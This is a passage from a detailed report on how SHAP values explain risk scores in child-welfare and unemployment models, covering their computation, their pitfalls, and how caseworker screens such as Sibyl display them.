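where $w_i$ is the factor's weight, $x_i$ is its value in this case and $\bar{x}_i$ is its average in the reference group. Suppose each earlier referral adds 3 points and the average family has 1.5 referrals. A family with four referrals gets a share of 3 × 2.5, or 7.5 points. A family with none gets minus 4.5 points, so a clean record counts as a reason for a lower score. Lundberg and Lee's version of this result gives the baseline as the model's constant term, but the shares add up to the prediction only if they start from the average output. Douglas County's lasso regression would need only its list of weights and the average of each factor.

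Tree models are more complicated, but they also have a fast, exact method for calculating each factor's share. A decision tree sends each case through a series of yes-or-no questions until it reaches a leaf, an endpoint with a fixed output. Popular methods such as XGBoost build hundreds of small trees and add up their outputs. Only the factors on the path to a leaf can affect whether a case reaches it. A tree six questions deep has at most six such factors per leaf, even if the whole model uses 800. The software can calculate the shares for each leaf, then add them up across all the leaves and trees.

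*Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles* (2017) describes how software can track the proportion of all groups of factors that would reach each leaf of a tree, instead of testing each group separately. The number of steps grows with the number of trees times the number of leaves per tree times the square of the depth. For 1,000 trees with 64 leaves and a depth of six, that is on the order of 2.3 million steps, which an ordinary computer can handle easily. With independent drawing, the results are exact for the chosen reference cases.

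This speed makes it practical for an agency to use a complex model and still explain every score. In *Predicting, explaining, and understanding risk of long-term unemployment*, Martínez de Rituerto de Troya, Chen and colleagues built models from the records of 3.5 million people registered with Portugal's public employment service. The service could help only a limited number of people, so the researchers compared models by their precision among the tenth of jobseekers with the highest scores. XGBoost consistently did better than logistic regression, the usual choice in this field. The researchers then used SHAP to show counselors the factors behind each jobseeker's score. Some counselors had said they ignored the existing risk report because they did not understand it. This weakens the argument for accepting a less accurate model for the sake of simplicity.

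For other kinds of model, developers usually estimate SHAP values by sampling. They can pick orders at random and average what each factor adds, but halving the typical error takes about four times as many orders. They can also use Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP, which calculates the average prediction for a sample of groups and fits a linear regression to the results, with one coefficient per factor. Lundberg and Lee chose the regression weights so that the coefficients would be exactly the Shapley values if every group were included.

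The best sampling method depends on the number of factors. Chen and colleagues tested several methods on three data sets. With 10 and 79 factors, a version of Kernel SHAP that pairs each sampled group of factors with the group of all remaining factors settled fastest. With 280 factors, methods that spent more of their samples on factors with highly variable effects did better. They could use few samples on the many factors that contributed almost nothing, which might also make them suitable for child-protection models with hundreds of factors.

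Sampling can be slow. Lundberg and colleagues estimated that sampling would have taken almost two days of processor time to explain their kidney disease model, which used 333 factors, and more than three years to calculate the interaction values. The results also vary from run to run, so two printouts for the same family could show slightly different shares, and factors with similar shares might even swap places. An agency that gives explanations to parents or courts would do well to use an exact method where one exists, or at least to save the original output.

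### The units of a SHAP value

SHAP values have the same units as the model output they divide. For many models that predict a yes-or-no outcome, those units are log-odds rather than probabilities. The odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, so a 10 percent risk has odds of 1 to 9. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio, here about −2.2. According to the SHAP documentation, SHAP values are in log-odds by default for XGBoost classifiers but in probabilities for random forests built with the scikit-learn package.

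Converting the worked case to log-odds barely changes each factor's share of the total, but it shrinks the interaction between the earlier referral and the infant. Suppose, for simplicity, that there is only one reference family, so the percentages in the table are single predictions and not averages. The SHAP values become 0.75 for the referral, 0.61 for the infant and 0.17 for benefits. They sum to 1.53, the distance from 10 to 34 percent in log-odds, and the referral still accounts for about 49 percent of that total. If the separate effects of the referral and the infant simply added up in log-odds, the prediction with both would be about 27 percent. This is closer to the actual 30 percent than the 24 percent expected from adding the effects in percentage points. How much two factors seem to reinforce each other therefore depends partly on the units.

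The share of 0.75 for the earlier referral means that the referral multiplies the odds by about 2.1. A caseworker could easily misread the number as three quarters of a percentage point, or as 75 percent. Shares can't be converted to percentage points at a fixed rate, because the same step in log-odds changes the probability by different amounts at different levels of risk. A share of 1 would raise a 5 percent risk to about 12.5 percent, but a 50 percent risk to about 73 percent. Developers can convert the total back to a probability, but not each share separately. The software can also divide the probability directly, but for tree models this works only with independent drawing.

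Allegheny and Douglas County convert the predicted probability into a score from 1 to 20. SHAP values in percentage points add up to the probability, not to the score, and the scores cover unequal ranges of risk. Going by Douglas County's removal rates, the eight lowest scores cover fewer than 5 percentage points of risk, and the other 12 cover about 30. A factor that adds 3 percentage points might move a low-risk child up several scores and leave a high-risk child on the same one. The top score has no upper cut-off, so children who get it can differ widely in risk.

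A family's ranking also depends on other families' predicted risks. If developers set the cut-offs so that each score covers a twentieth of past cases, updating the cut-offs later could change a family's score without changing its predicted risk or SHAP values.

Developers could apply SHAP to the 1 to 20 score itself, but rounding would then affect the shares. In the worked case, benefits raise the average prediction from 18 to 20 percent when the earlier referral is fixed. With a single reference family, if both predictions convert to the same score, benefits add nothing at that step, even though the model's prediction has changed. It is simpler to show the predicted probability next to the score, so that caseworkers can see the number that the SHAP values add up to.

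## What SHAP values leave out, and whether a simpler model avoids the problem

A SHAP chart can correctly divide a prediction among the model's factors and still mislead its reader. Each factor's share depends on the reference group the developer chose and on which overlapping factors the model includes. A caseworker cannot learn from these shares what would happen if a factor changed, or whether the prediction is accurate. Some critics of SHAP would prefer that agencies use models simple enough to need no separate explanation.

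### The choice of reference group

Suppose a linear model adds 0.2 to a child's risk, in log-odds, for each earlier referral, and a child has had three. Changing the reference group can change the SHAP value for those referrals without changing the child's prediction. If children in the reference group average five referrals, the SHAP value is 0.2 × (3 − 5), or −0.4, and the child's history appears to lower the risk. If they average 0.3, the SHAP value is 0.2 × (3 − 0.3), or +0.54, and the same history appears to raise it.

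The developers of Sibyl, a tool that shows explanations to call screeners in a Colorado child-welfare department, noticed this effect. In MIT News' *Making machine learning more useful to high-stakes decision makers*, lead author Alexandra Zytek explains that three past referrals may count in a child's favor because the database average can be far higher. A screener who sees this might stop trusting a model that is working correctly, or might conclude that referrals protect children.

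Both SHAP values are correct, but for different questions. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, interpret SHAP values as explaining why the model made this prediction instead of the average one. They add that there may be no real case with the average prediction, so readers may find the comparison hard to picture. A caseworker is more likely to compare a family with others they have met.

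Even with more computing power, SHAP values calculated with different reference data need not converge as the sample grows, because different reference data define different target values (*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, 2026). *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) notes that tables of personal data rarely have a neutral reference point, and that choosing zeros, averages or medians can fundamentally change each feature's share of the score.

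*RelShap* (2026), by contrast, argues that the choice of reference data makes a negligible difference if the data resemble what the model was trained on. This should reassure a developer who is deciding whether to sample from the training records or the whole database, but it does not help a parent who assumes the chart compares their child with families in general. The training records cover only families that someone reported. Printing the average number of referrals in the reference data beside the child's own number would at least make the comparison visible.

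### Overlapping factors

Agency records often contain several signs of the same circumstance. A poor family may receive benefits, live in public housing and have an address in a poor neighborhood. Kumar and colleagues show how duplicate factors affect SHAP values.

In an invented example, a model predicts a 10 percent chance of removal on average. Knowing only that a family has an earlier referral raises the prediction to 16 percent, and knowing only that it receives benefits raises it to 20 percent. Knowing both raises it to 30 percent. The developer then adds a factor for public housing, and the families who live in public housing are exactly those who receive benefits. Every family's prediction stays the same, but the share of it that SHAP assigns to each factor changes.

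| Factor | Share with two factors (points) | Share with three factors (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier referral | 8 | 8.67 |
| Public benefits | 12 | 5.67 |
| Public housing | not included | 5.67 |

The referral now has the largest share, so a caseworker who looks only at the top factor would miss the role of poverty. The two poverty factors together get about 11.3 points, not the original 12. These figures come from drawing the missing factors given the known ones. Drawing them independently splits the credit in a similar way if the model gives weight to both copies. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) confirms that even exact Shapley values can be inconsistent when one factor duplicates another. A developer can avoid the split by treating benefits and housing as a single factor, which gets 12 points again, but someone has to decide which factors belong together.

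The same thing can happen with race or age. *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (Wan, Belo and Zejnilović, 2022), which discusses explanations in a public employment service, warns that including several factors that depend on a protected attribute can push the attribute itself down the ranking and make it look unimportant. If the developer leaves race out, a neighborhood factor may stand in for it, and when factor values are drawn independently, the chart will show only the neighborhood. Kumar and colleagues point out that two fairness audits of effectively the same model could produce different figures, depending on whether a sensitive factor and its perfect stand-in are counted separately.

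Overlap also makes rankings unstable when an agency retrains its model. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove in *The Attribution Impossibility* that when factors overlap, no ranking can include every factor, be faithful to the model and stay stable across retraining. Changing only the random numbers used in training can reverse the order of two interchangeable factors half the time. They found unstable rankings in 68 percent of 77 public data sets. The lasso, which Douglas County uses, is an extreme case because it can give all the weight to one of two overlapping factors and none to the other.

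Caraker and colleagues recommend training at least 25 models and ranking the factors by their average SHAP importance across them. This brings reversals below 1 percent and shows interchangeable factors as tied. However, an average over 25 models does not describe the single model behind a family's score. An agency could avoid this problem by using the models' average prediction as the score, since the SHAP values of an averaged model are the averages of the individual models' SHAP values. The theorem is about overall rankings across retrained models. One family's explanation stays the same if the model and reference data stay fixed and the calculation is exact.

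Other fixes use information about which factors cause which. Kumar and colleagues describe a variant that averages only over orders in which causes come before their effects, so a duplicate that is merely an effect gets no credit. *Causal SHAP* (2025) builds a causal graph, a map of which factors influence which others, into the calculation while keeping SHAP's three properties. But someone has to supply the map or estimate it from data, and influence may run both ways. Poverty may lead to referrals, and an investigation may cause a parent to lose their job. Kumar and colleagues consider the need for prior causal knowledge a significant limitation.

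### What would happen if a factor changed

A jobseeker may want to use an explanation to improve their prediction, but SHAP values can mislead them about how to do so. Kumar and colleagues demonstrate this with a curve that rises to a peak and then falls. In an employment version with invented figures, a model predicts the chance of finding work from the number of training courses a person has taken. It predicts 40 percent for no courses, 50 percent for one, 60 percent for two and 50 percent for three. Half of the reference group has taken no courses and half has taken one, so the baseline is 45 percent. A jobseeker with two courses gets a SHAP value of +15 points. A counselor might take this as a reason to suggest a third course, which would lower the prediction by 10 points.

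Even a correct explanation of the model may be wrong about the jobseeker's life. Perhaps people who have taken three courses do worse because counselors send those with the greatest difficulties on the most courses, and the third course helps. Wan and colleagues warn that readers can easily mistake an explanation of the model for an explanation of the world.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that the first of these problems, predicting how the model itself would respond, is general. Their main theorem covers methods with two properties, both of which SHAP has. The shares must add up to the output's distance from the baseline, and when a model adds up separate effects, each factor's share must depend only on its own effect. If a model can take sufficiently complicated shapes, no rule for reading these shares is guaranteed to beat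 random guessing about whether raising a factor would raise or lower the output.

The proof works by keeping the model's behavior near the case fixed and changing it further away, where some of the reference cases lie. This can produce any SHAP value for the factor without altering what a small change to the case would do. Two models can therefore give a jobseeker the same SHAP value for courses even though one more course would help under the first model and hurt under the second.

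The theorem describes a worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested SHAP on models trained on real data. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard data sets, five of tables and three of images. SHAP was close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Simpler methods that use only the model's behavior near the case did much better on some of the tables. The experiments did not include tree models such as XGBoost, so they do not show how often SHAP would mislead a counselor whose agency uses one.

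The theorem does not apply to linear models, but readers still need to know the baseline. In the first example, the SHAP value is −0.4 even though the factor raises risk. A reader can recover the weight of 0.2 only by dividing −0.4 by −2, the difference from the average.

Bilodeau and colleagues suggest a more direct test: change the entry and run the model again. If the entry is the number of courses or referrals, this takes only a few runs. Checking many factors together takes far more. In one of their examples, detecting whether a model responds to small changes in ten factors takes roughly 20,000 runs. The test shows only how the model behaves, so the counselor would still need other evidence that a course helps people find work.

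### When the deciding factor gets zero

Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva showed in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) that exact Shapley values can give credit to a factor that is irrelevant to a prediction and no credit to a relevant one. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example with two factors. The table below converts its numbers into chances of removal.

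| Open case | Earlier referral | Prediction (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 30 |
| Yes | No | 30 |
| No | Yes | 35 |
| No | No | 15 |

If the four kinds of family are equally common, the baseline is 27.5 percent. For a family with both an open case and an earlier referral, the prediction is 30 percent, and SHAP attributes the entire 2.5-point difference to the referral. Yet the model predicts 30 percent for any family with an open case, with or without a referral. The open case gets zero because it raises the average prediction by 2.5 points when it is added first and lowers it by 2.5 points when it is added after the referral.

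*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) considers the objection that SHAP and the critics' own test of relevance may measure different things. The critics reply that they cannot see how a score of zero for the deciding factor could fail to mislead people. The objection still has some force, because SHAP always gives a zero to a factor that never affects the output, but a factor with a zero may still have an effect. The referral matters for families without an open case, and the baseline includes those families. The zero is calculated correctly, but a caseworker who took it to mean that the open case made no difference would be wrong, since closing the case would raise the prediction to 35 percent.

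Létoffé and colleagues propose replacing the average predictions in Shapley's formula with a score of 1 for any group of factors that guarantees the prediction and 0 for any other group. They compared the resulting rankings with SHAP's, using a measure that runs from 0 for no overlap among the top factors to 1 for a perfect match. The average overlap ranged from 0.05 to 0.84 across ten tabular data sets, so their claim of "essentially no correlation" is overstated. Low overlap does not show which ranking is more useful, because the two methods measure different things.

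### Disagreement between methods

SHAP is one of several feature attribution methods, and they often produce different explanations for the same prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 21 said they had often encountered such disagreements. One data scientist described seeing a bankruptcy count toward a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another. This person would have trusted the prediction with the first explanation but not with the second.

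The researchers then compared six methods. One was a version of SHAP, and another was LIME, which fits a simple model to the predictions around a single case. The other four measure how the output responds to changes in the factors. The data included 4,937 defendants scored by COMPAS, an American tool for predicting reoffending. For a neural network trained on these records, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes produced negatively correlated rankings, so factors near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other. The methods generally disagreed more on a set of German credit records, which had 20 factors instead of seven.

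Some disagreement between explanations is expected because SHAP compares a case with a baseline, while other methods measure the effect of small changes to the case. It becomes a problem when people treat the answers as interchangeable. In a follow-up study that showed participants conflicting explanations, 86 percent of responses indicated that they either relied on arbitrary rules, such as picking a favorite method, or did not know how to choose. They picked SHAP about two thirds of the time when it was an option. SHAP's popularity in agencies is therefore weak evidence that it suits their purpose.

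*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more often. That would spare caseworkers some confusion, but two methods that agree can both be misleading about what would happen if a factor changed.

### Accuracy, uncertainty and the predicted outcome

SHAP values add up to the prediction whether or not the prediction is accurate. In *From rules to forests*, Junquera and Kern (2025) trained four models on 2017 to 2020 unemployment records from Catalonia's public employment service and tested them on records from 2022, when 16.6 percent of spells of unemployment lasted at least a year. Logistic regression predicted about twice that share, and even the closest model, a form of gradient boosting, predicted about 28 percent. SHAP values could still have added up exactly to each of these inflated predictions. One likely reason the predictions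 were too high is that the training data included 2020, when the share was 32.8 percent.

The chart also leaves out uncertainty. One jobseeker may resemble thousands of people in the training records and another only a dozen, but both can have the same prediction and the same SHAP values. The chart also doesn't show a counselor whether another reasonable model disagrees. Junquera and Kern compared which jobseekers their logistic regression and random forest labeled high-risk, and found agreement of 0.58 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. For many people, the label therefore depended on the choice of model, and SHAP could have explained either label.

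SHAP values also cannot show whether the agency chose the right outcome to predict. Agencies need separate evidence for all of this, such as recent error rates, the number of similar past cases and a justification for predicting that outcome.

### Interpretable models and their cost

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that organizations should stop explaining black-box models in high-stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead. She reasoned that a separate explanation cannot match the model completely, because if it did, it could replace the model. She also argued that a simple model is often just as accurate when the data are well organized. If her argument holds for social agencies, they have little reason to accept SHAP's problems.

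Jobseeker data give mixed support for simpler models. Junquera and Kern compared two kinds of logistic regression with a random forest and gradient boosting, which both combine many decision trees. They measured how often a model gave a higher risk to a randomly chosen spell of unemployment that became long-term than to one that did not. On all the 2022 data, the figure was 74.2 percent for ordinary logistic regression and 76.3 percent for gradient boosting. Many agencies might accept that difference for a model they can read. Earlier research, including a German study, also found only modest gains from complex models.

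The gap was larger in a second test, which covered 11,082 unemployment spells that the service had already assessed with its own scoring rules. Junquera and Kern left out people who spoke neither Catalan nor Spanish and people who had joined employment programs, since the programs might have changed the outcome. Logistic regression ranked 64.6 percent of pairs correctly and the random forest 73.5 percent. With a strict cut-off for high risk, each model identified about 40 percent of the long-term spells, but 62 percent of the random forest's flags were correct, compared with 52 percent for logistic regression. If an agency used these flags to fill 100 places on a support program, the random forest would give ten more places to people who would otherwise have stayed unemployed for a year.

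The random forest's probabilities were also more accurate, with an average error of about 4 percentage points, compared with 12 for the regression. An agency could reduce this difference in error by adjusting the regression's probabilities to recent data, without changing how it ranks jobseekers. The service's own rules, whose weights came from human judgment, did worst, ranking only 59.3 percent of pairs correctly. An agency that uses such rules could therefore gain accuracy by switching to a regression, which it could still read.

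These results do not refute Rudin, because some interpretable models can do better than a plain regression. Generalized additive models, for example, fit a separate curve for each factor and could represent the rise and fall in the training-course example, but Junquera and Kern did not test them. Still, the results show that an agency cannot assume a simpler model will predict as well as a complex one. The Portuguese study, in which XGBoost consistently beat logistic regression, supports this conclusion.

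An interpretable model also has to be short enough to read. The Catalan models started from 77 predictors, and Douglas County's regression uses 460 factors. According to MIT News, the model behind Sibyl used more than 100, and screeners found many of them confusing. The researchers concluded that even a simple model can confuse people if its factors are not in plain language.

Reading a regression's weights directly solves only some of the problems with SHAP. A weight of 0.2 per referral doesn't depend on the reference group. But to explain why one child's score is high, the agency still has to compare the child with some baseline. If it multiplies the weight by the child's three referrals to get 0.6, it is comparing the child with one who has no referrals. Doing the same with a parent's age would compare the parent with someone aged zero. When factors overlap, a regression can still split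 the credit between them or hide one factor's contribution, and a weight is no better than a SHAP value at establishing a cause.

Developers can shorten a model by dropping factors, but SHAP values of zero in every observed case are not enough to make a factor safe to drop. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (2025) shows that the values must also be zero across artificial cases in which every factor varies independently over its full range. A simpler check is to retrain the model without the factor and compare its accuracy on new cases with the original model's.

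Even a short, clear model may not help people catch its mistakes. Kumar and colleagues cite an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and others in which participants who saw a clear model with few factors were better at predicting its output. But they were no better at following its predictions when that would have helped them, and they were worse at noticing and correcting its large errors, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

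## How SHAP values are shown to caseworkers

Someone has to decide how many SHAP values to show caseworkers on screen, in what order and with what wording. The best-documented attempt for social workers is Sibyl, the explanation tool mentioned earlier. Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021) designed it over about a year with 19 social workers and supervisors in Larimer County, Colorado, all of whom regularly screened reports of child abuse and neglect. The county was introducing a lasso regression model that used 461 factors. Like the Douglas County tool, the model predicts removal from home within two years and converts the prediction to a score from 1 to 20.

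### Five possible screens

The researchers began in December 2019 by watching teams screen reports without a score. Teams spent five to ten minutes on each report, much of it naming and weighing facts that made abuse more or less likely, such as the child's age or a trusted adult in the child's life.

Next, three teams each decided on seven to nine past reports, seeing the score but no reasons for it. They tended to ignore a score that contradicted their intuition. One team told the researchers, "Wish we knew how we got to the score", and worried that some people would look only at the number. In interviews, the screeners said they wanted to know why the model made a prediction and how much each factor mattered. They also wanted to know what changes in a child's situation could reduce the risk, but the model cannot show this because it does not represent causes.

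The researchers then drew up five screens and asked the screeners about them.

| Screen | What it showed | Screeners' reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Case-Specific Details | SHAP values for one child, as a table with bars | The most interesting of the five |
| Sandbox | The new score after changing up to four factors, or after reversing any yes-or-no factor | Easy to mistake for advice on what to do; useful for reviewing past decisions |
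| Similar Cases | Timelines of past cases with similar factor values | Could bias decisions or become self-fulfilling |
| Factor Importance | A ranking of factors for the model as a whole | Too much to read during a decision; useful for training |
| Factor Distributions | Factor values among past children with the same score, and the share of them removed from home | Too much to read during a decision; useful for training |

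The teams probably preferred the SHAP table because it resembled what they already did. It showed them, on one page, reasons for and against that were specific to the child they were discussing. The last two screens described the model, and the screeners had little interest in how it worked. The Sandbox helped only if someone had a particular "what if" question.

This resemblance can also mislead. When a team calls a fact a risk factor, they mean that it makes the child less safe, whereas a long bar in the SHAP table means that the fact moved the predicted chance of removal away from the average. Zytek and colleagues noticed that screeners wanted explanations that were accurate about the case more than ones with high fidelity to the model, which are the only kind SHAP can provide.

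### From 461 factors to a readable table

The first version of the table listed every factor, although many had a weight at or near zero. One participant asked to see only the "material" ones. The revised table shows ten factors by default. A button opens the full list, which users can search or filter by category.

Hiding the small factors can misrepresent a child's overall risk, a problem the paper does not discuss. Suppose the ten largest SHAP values add up to +0.8 in log-odds, and a hundred smaller ones add up to −0.5. The screen would make the child's risk look far above average, but the full total is only +0.3. A single row for "all other factors" would fix this without adding much to read.

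The researchers also changed the vocabulary, using "factor" because screeners knew that word better than "feature". They avoided "positive" and "negative" because a positive contribution raises the risk score, which screeners see as bad. Instead, the table uses red bars pointing right for "risk factors", which raise the score, and blue bars pointing left for "protective factors", which lower it. Screeners were used to listing the two kinds side by side, so the researchers added a view with that layout.

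Overlapping factors caused another problem. The model had a factor for the child's age in years and a separate yes-or-no factor for each age group, so the table could show a large contribution from an age group and none from age itself. In the Sandbox, a participant was unsure whether changing one of these factors would change the others. The researchers merged such factors and added up their SHAP values. In an invented example, +0.5 for being under one, −0.1 for age in years and +0.05 for not being in an older group would become a single bar of +0.45.

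For a regression whose missing factors are drawn independently, that sum equals the share age would get as a single factor. The two can differ for other models or other ways of calculating SHAP values, as the earlier example with public benefits and public housing showed. A designer who uses this fix for a more complex model should recalculate the share for the whole group.

The first version of the table paired a description of each yes-or-no factor with "True" or "False", which matches how the model stores the information but is awkward to read. A participant asked for plain statements, so the revised table replaces "child has siblings: False" with "child does not have siblings".

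None of these changes would have helped the participant who saw a large blue bar for two parents' missing dates of birth, "which I can't imagine is protective". The bar may well have been calculated correctly. A regression can give missing dates a negative weight, perhaps because records are less complete for families the agency has rarely dealt with. The missing dates would then lower the predicted chance of removal, but "protective" implies that they keep the child safe. Because SHAP values are measured against a baseline, two earlier referrals are also labelled "protective" if the average referred child has more. "Lowers the score" is a clumsier heading, but it would be correct in both cases.

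The order of the rows may matter too. Zytek and colleagues suggest that listing protective factors first could lead to different decisions from listing risk factors first, because people give too much weight to whatever comes to mind most easily. They did not test this. The optional side-by-side view should reduce the problem because it puts neither list above the other.

### What the user study measured

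The researchers tested Sibyl on 12 data scientists and social scientists, then on 13 of the county's screeners. Participants watched a short video and received seven case descriptions, each with a score and all of Sibyl's screens except Similar Cases. For each case, they decided whether to investigate, rated their confidence and their trust in the prediction, and marked the screens that had helped. The screeners completed 73 case analyses and the first group completed 75.

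| Screen | Called helpful by screeners (% of analyses) | Called helpful by the others (% of analyses) |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP table | 91.8 | 90.7 |
| Factor Distributions | 20.5 | 8.0 |
| Sandbox | 16.4 | 22.6 |
| Factor Importance | 0 | 0 |

The SHAP table had the advantage of being the default screen, and people in a hurry may not open the others. The researchers also made some changes, including the cut to ten factors, in response to comments from the study, so these ratings apply partly to an earlier design.

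Novices who had never screened a case found the table helpful about as often as professional screeners did, but they reported using the model "a lot" or "a great deal" in 46.4 percent of cases, compared with 15.6 percent for the screeners. One novice who did not understand a case description decided to "completely defer to the model here". Another used the score to justify dismissing a report without looking closely at the factors.

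The screeners also explained what had made them trust the model more or less. In the 41 answers from cases with at least moderate trust, their most common reason was that the score agreed with their intuition. They gave this reason ten times, and in three more answers they mentioned that the explanation agreed with their intuition. They praised the display of risk and protective factors in general in eight answers, named particular factors in another eight, and cited the number of factors in five (for example, "Very few risk factors").

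Trusting a score because of the number of rows in its explanation is worrying, because that number depends on how developers divided up the records and how many rows the designer chose to display. A model with one factor for age and a model with six could make the same prediction. It is more natural to trust a score that matches intuition, but screeners who trust only the scores they agree with will become more confident without correcting any mistakes.

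Only 12 answers explained low trust. Three said the score contradicted the screener's intuition, and three said the model had not considered a key fact, such as that the case was a matter for law enforcement. Distrust for the second reason is much closer to appropriate reliance, since a missing fact could make the score wrong for that family. Two answers disputed the weight given to a factor, two described confusing information and two asked for more information. Zytek and colleagues saw no sign of screeners using the explanations to correct errors in the model's logic. Screeners who thought a score was wrong tended to disregard the model altogether.

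The study itself may have caused some of the confusion. The case descriptions were real reports with the names changed, but to protect privacy, the researchers generated artificial factor values with software, modeled to resemble real records. The table therefore did not describe the family in the report, and some participants noticed discrepancies.

Artificial records also have no later outcomes, so the researchers did not measure whether anyone made better decisions, and they had no comparison group that saw only the score. Rhema Vaithianathan, one of the study's four authors, led the work on the county's risk model and had an interest in its acceptance. The study is good evidence about which display screeners like and what confuses them, but it does not show that the SHAP table helped them judge a score.

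### What Allegheny's workers wanted to know

Researchers with no stake in the model found that workers in Allegheny County, where the screen shows only a score or a label, also wanted to see reasons. *Why Do I Care What's Similar?* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 12 call screeners and supervisors about ten possible changes to the tool. The interviews used sketches and questions rather than working software, so the answers are predictions about what would help.

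One sketch listed the factors that had influenced the score beside facts the tool could not take into account. Six of the eight workers who discussed it thought it would help. One supervisor said that if the top factors had little relevance to the case, the list would give grounds to override the score. Another wanted to know how much weight the tool gave to public assistance compared with a high income.

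A SHAP table could show how much weight each factor had in the score, but not the relevant facts the tool did not use. A designer would have to list those by hand, based on what screeners normally consider. The list might include the caller's account or help from a grandparent.

Allegheny's screeners have already gathered a family's history by the time they run the tool, so one of them wanted the screen to highlight only unusual factors that had pushed the score up or down. A table sorted by the size of each factor's contribution may instead repeat, in its top rows, the long record of referrals that the screener has just read, while the one surprising factor is in twelfth place and hidden by default.

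Workers also wanted to see the records behind each factor. When a sketch showed a mother's fourth referral, a screener asked, "What is in the report?" All four referrals could concern the same incident, or feuding neighbors could be reporting each other in retaliation. If the model uses only the number of referrals, four malicious calls get the same SHAP value as reports of four separate injuries. A link from that factor to the four reports would let the screener distinguish these cases, and would probably be more useful than a more precise bar on the SHAP chart.

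All eight workers who considered removing information from the calculation liked the idea. They wanted to leave out dead relatives or a father's jail term from ten years earlier. Larimer's screeners had rarely found the Sandbox helpful, perhaps because it let them explore the score but not correct it. Two Allegheny screeners at first worried that they might make biased choices. Workers suggested showing supervisors both the original and the adjusted score, with a written reason for the change.

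These safeguards would help, but a screener could still remove factors until the score matched a decision already made. The county would also need to test the adjusted scores, since evidence about the accuracy of the original scores would not apply to them.

Workers disagreed about whether seeing similar past cases would help. Six of nine thought it would be at least somewhat useful, but one supervisor objected, "Why do I care what's similar? It's not this case." Workers were also divided on a curve showing the uncertainty around a score, which one screener expected to be confusing. They preferred a list of what made a case unusual. One remembered a child with serious behavioral health problems who had received a low score because the services were in another county. The bars in a SHAP table would not have shown that the records of those services were missing.

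### Factor displays in use

It is unclear whether Larimer County's screeners ever used Sibyl for live decisions. Zytek, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Lessons from Usable ML Deployments and Application to Wind Turbine Monitoring*, call the child-welfare project a "deployment" but report no live decisions or results from it. The Centre for Social Data Analytics, which helped introduce the risk model, mentions interviews and user studies in its summary of the earlier work by Zytek and colleagues, but no deployment. Safe and Stable Futures, a group that promotes such models, lists Larimer among the Colorado counties that have put one into practice, but does not describe what Larimer's staff see.

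By 2023, the Sibyl team was adapting the tool for engineers who monitor wind turbines. It kept the SHAP table and brought back similar cases, this time because users asked for them. The team had also decided that formal user studies take too much of users' time and miss the complexity of real decisions. It planned to collect one to three months of data from live use and compare them with data from similar past periods.

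The team thought one promising measure was the share of alerts that staff investigated further. Agencies should be careful about adopting it, since more persuasive explanations could raise that share without improving decisions.

Estonia's unemployment insurance fund has gone further in showing staff the factors behind an assessment. *Decision support tool „OTT“ for employment counsellors in the Estonian PES* (Leinuste, 2021) describes a random forest model that all the fund's counselors have been able to use since October 2020. A sample screen shows a jobseeker's chance of moving into work as 36 percent, labels it "very low" and lists the main factors affecting the assessment. Counselors must give feedback on the tool's assessments. Six months after the launch, seminars showed that counselors' knowledge of the tool was "patchy" and that the user manual was not enough.

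The OECD's entry on the new version, *OTT2* (2026), reports that counselors use the tool in their daily work. The tool now updates each assessment as circumstances change, for example when a jobseeker completes a course, and shows how the main factors develop over time. This could help counselors notice trends that a single list hides, such as a prediction that worsens month after month. The entry does not name the method that selects the factors.

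It acknowledges that developers built the first version without involving counselors, which led to problems with trust. Newer staff were more likely than experienced colleagues to use it. For the second version, the fund consulted counselors from the start. If trust has improved, the consultation may have helped as much as the list of factors.

*Too Far Away from the Job Market* reports that caseworkers at Sweden's public employment service found individual automated recommendations hard to understand, even though they saw a ranked list naming ten factors. One caseworker said that "sometimes one cannot really understand what tilts the scale". The agency's software always put the length of unemployment first in its written rationale and ranked the other factors with LIME rather than SHAP.

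The written rationale named the factors but did not explain whether each one helped or hurt. SHAP values would add a direction and a size, but these alone would not show whether a factor counted for or against a place in the program. The Swedish program was for people at a moderate distance from the job market. Its rules combined the predicted chance of finding work with the length of unemployment, and sorted people into "too near", "suitable" and "too far". A factor that raises the chance of finding work counts against a place for someone judged too near, but could help someone judged too far get one. A SHAP chart of the probability would show the same upward bar for both people, so the caseworker would also need to see the thresholds and which side of them the jobseeker was on.

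Los Angeles County takes an approach closer to what the Allegheny screener wanted. *Los Angeles County Risk Stratification Model* (Putnam-Hornstein, Vaithianathan and colleagues, 2022) describes a report that supervisors in the pilot offices helped to design. It shows selected factors from the model and alerts about parts of a family's history that supervisors often look for and that take a long time to find. The report is meant to save supervisors time gathering information, and they can use it without knowing how each item affected the score. It is available for every open investigation in those offices, whatever the score.

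By June 2026, the county had extended the project to all its regional offices. A July update, *Los Angeles County Risk Stratification Model* (Putnam-Hornstein, Vaithianathan and colleagues, 2026), reports that deaths and near-deaths following the highest-risk investigations were 23 percent lower in pilot offices than in others. The pilot also brought closer supervision of these cases, so it is unclear how much, if at all, displaying the factors contributed to the difference.

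The same update describes a limit that would affect any factor display. In July 2025, three offices began using low scores to pick out investigations that might be unnecessary. All three found that the tool sometimes selected neglect reports that clearly needed investigation based on the caller's account. The families typically had little recorded history, which led to a low score. A SHAP table would probably have shown a column of blue bars for the absence of earlier reports, making a lack of information look like evidence of low risk.

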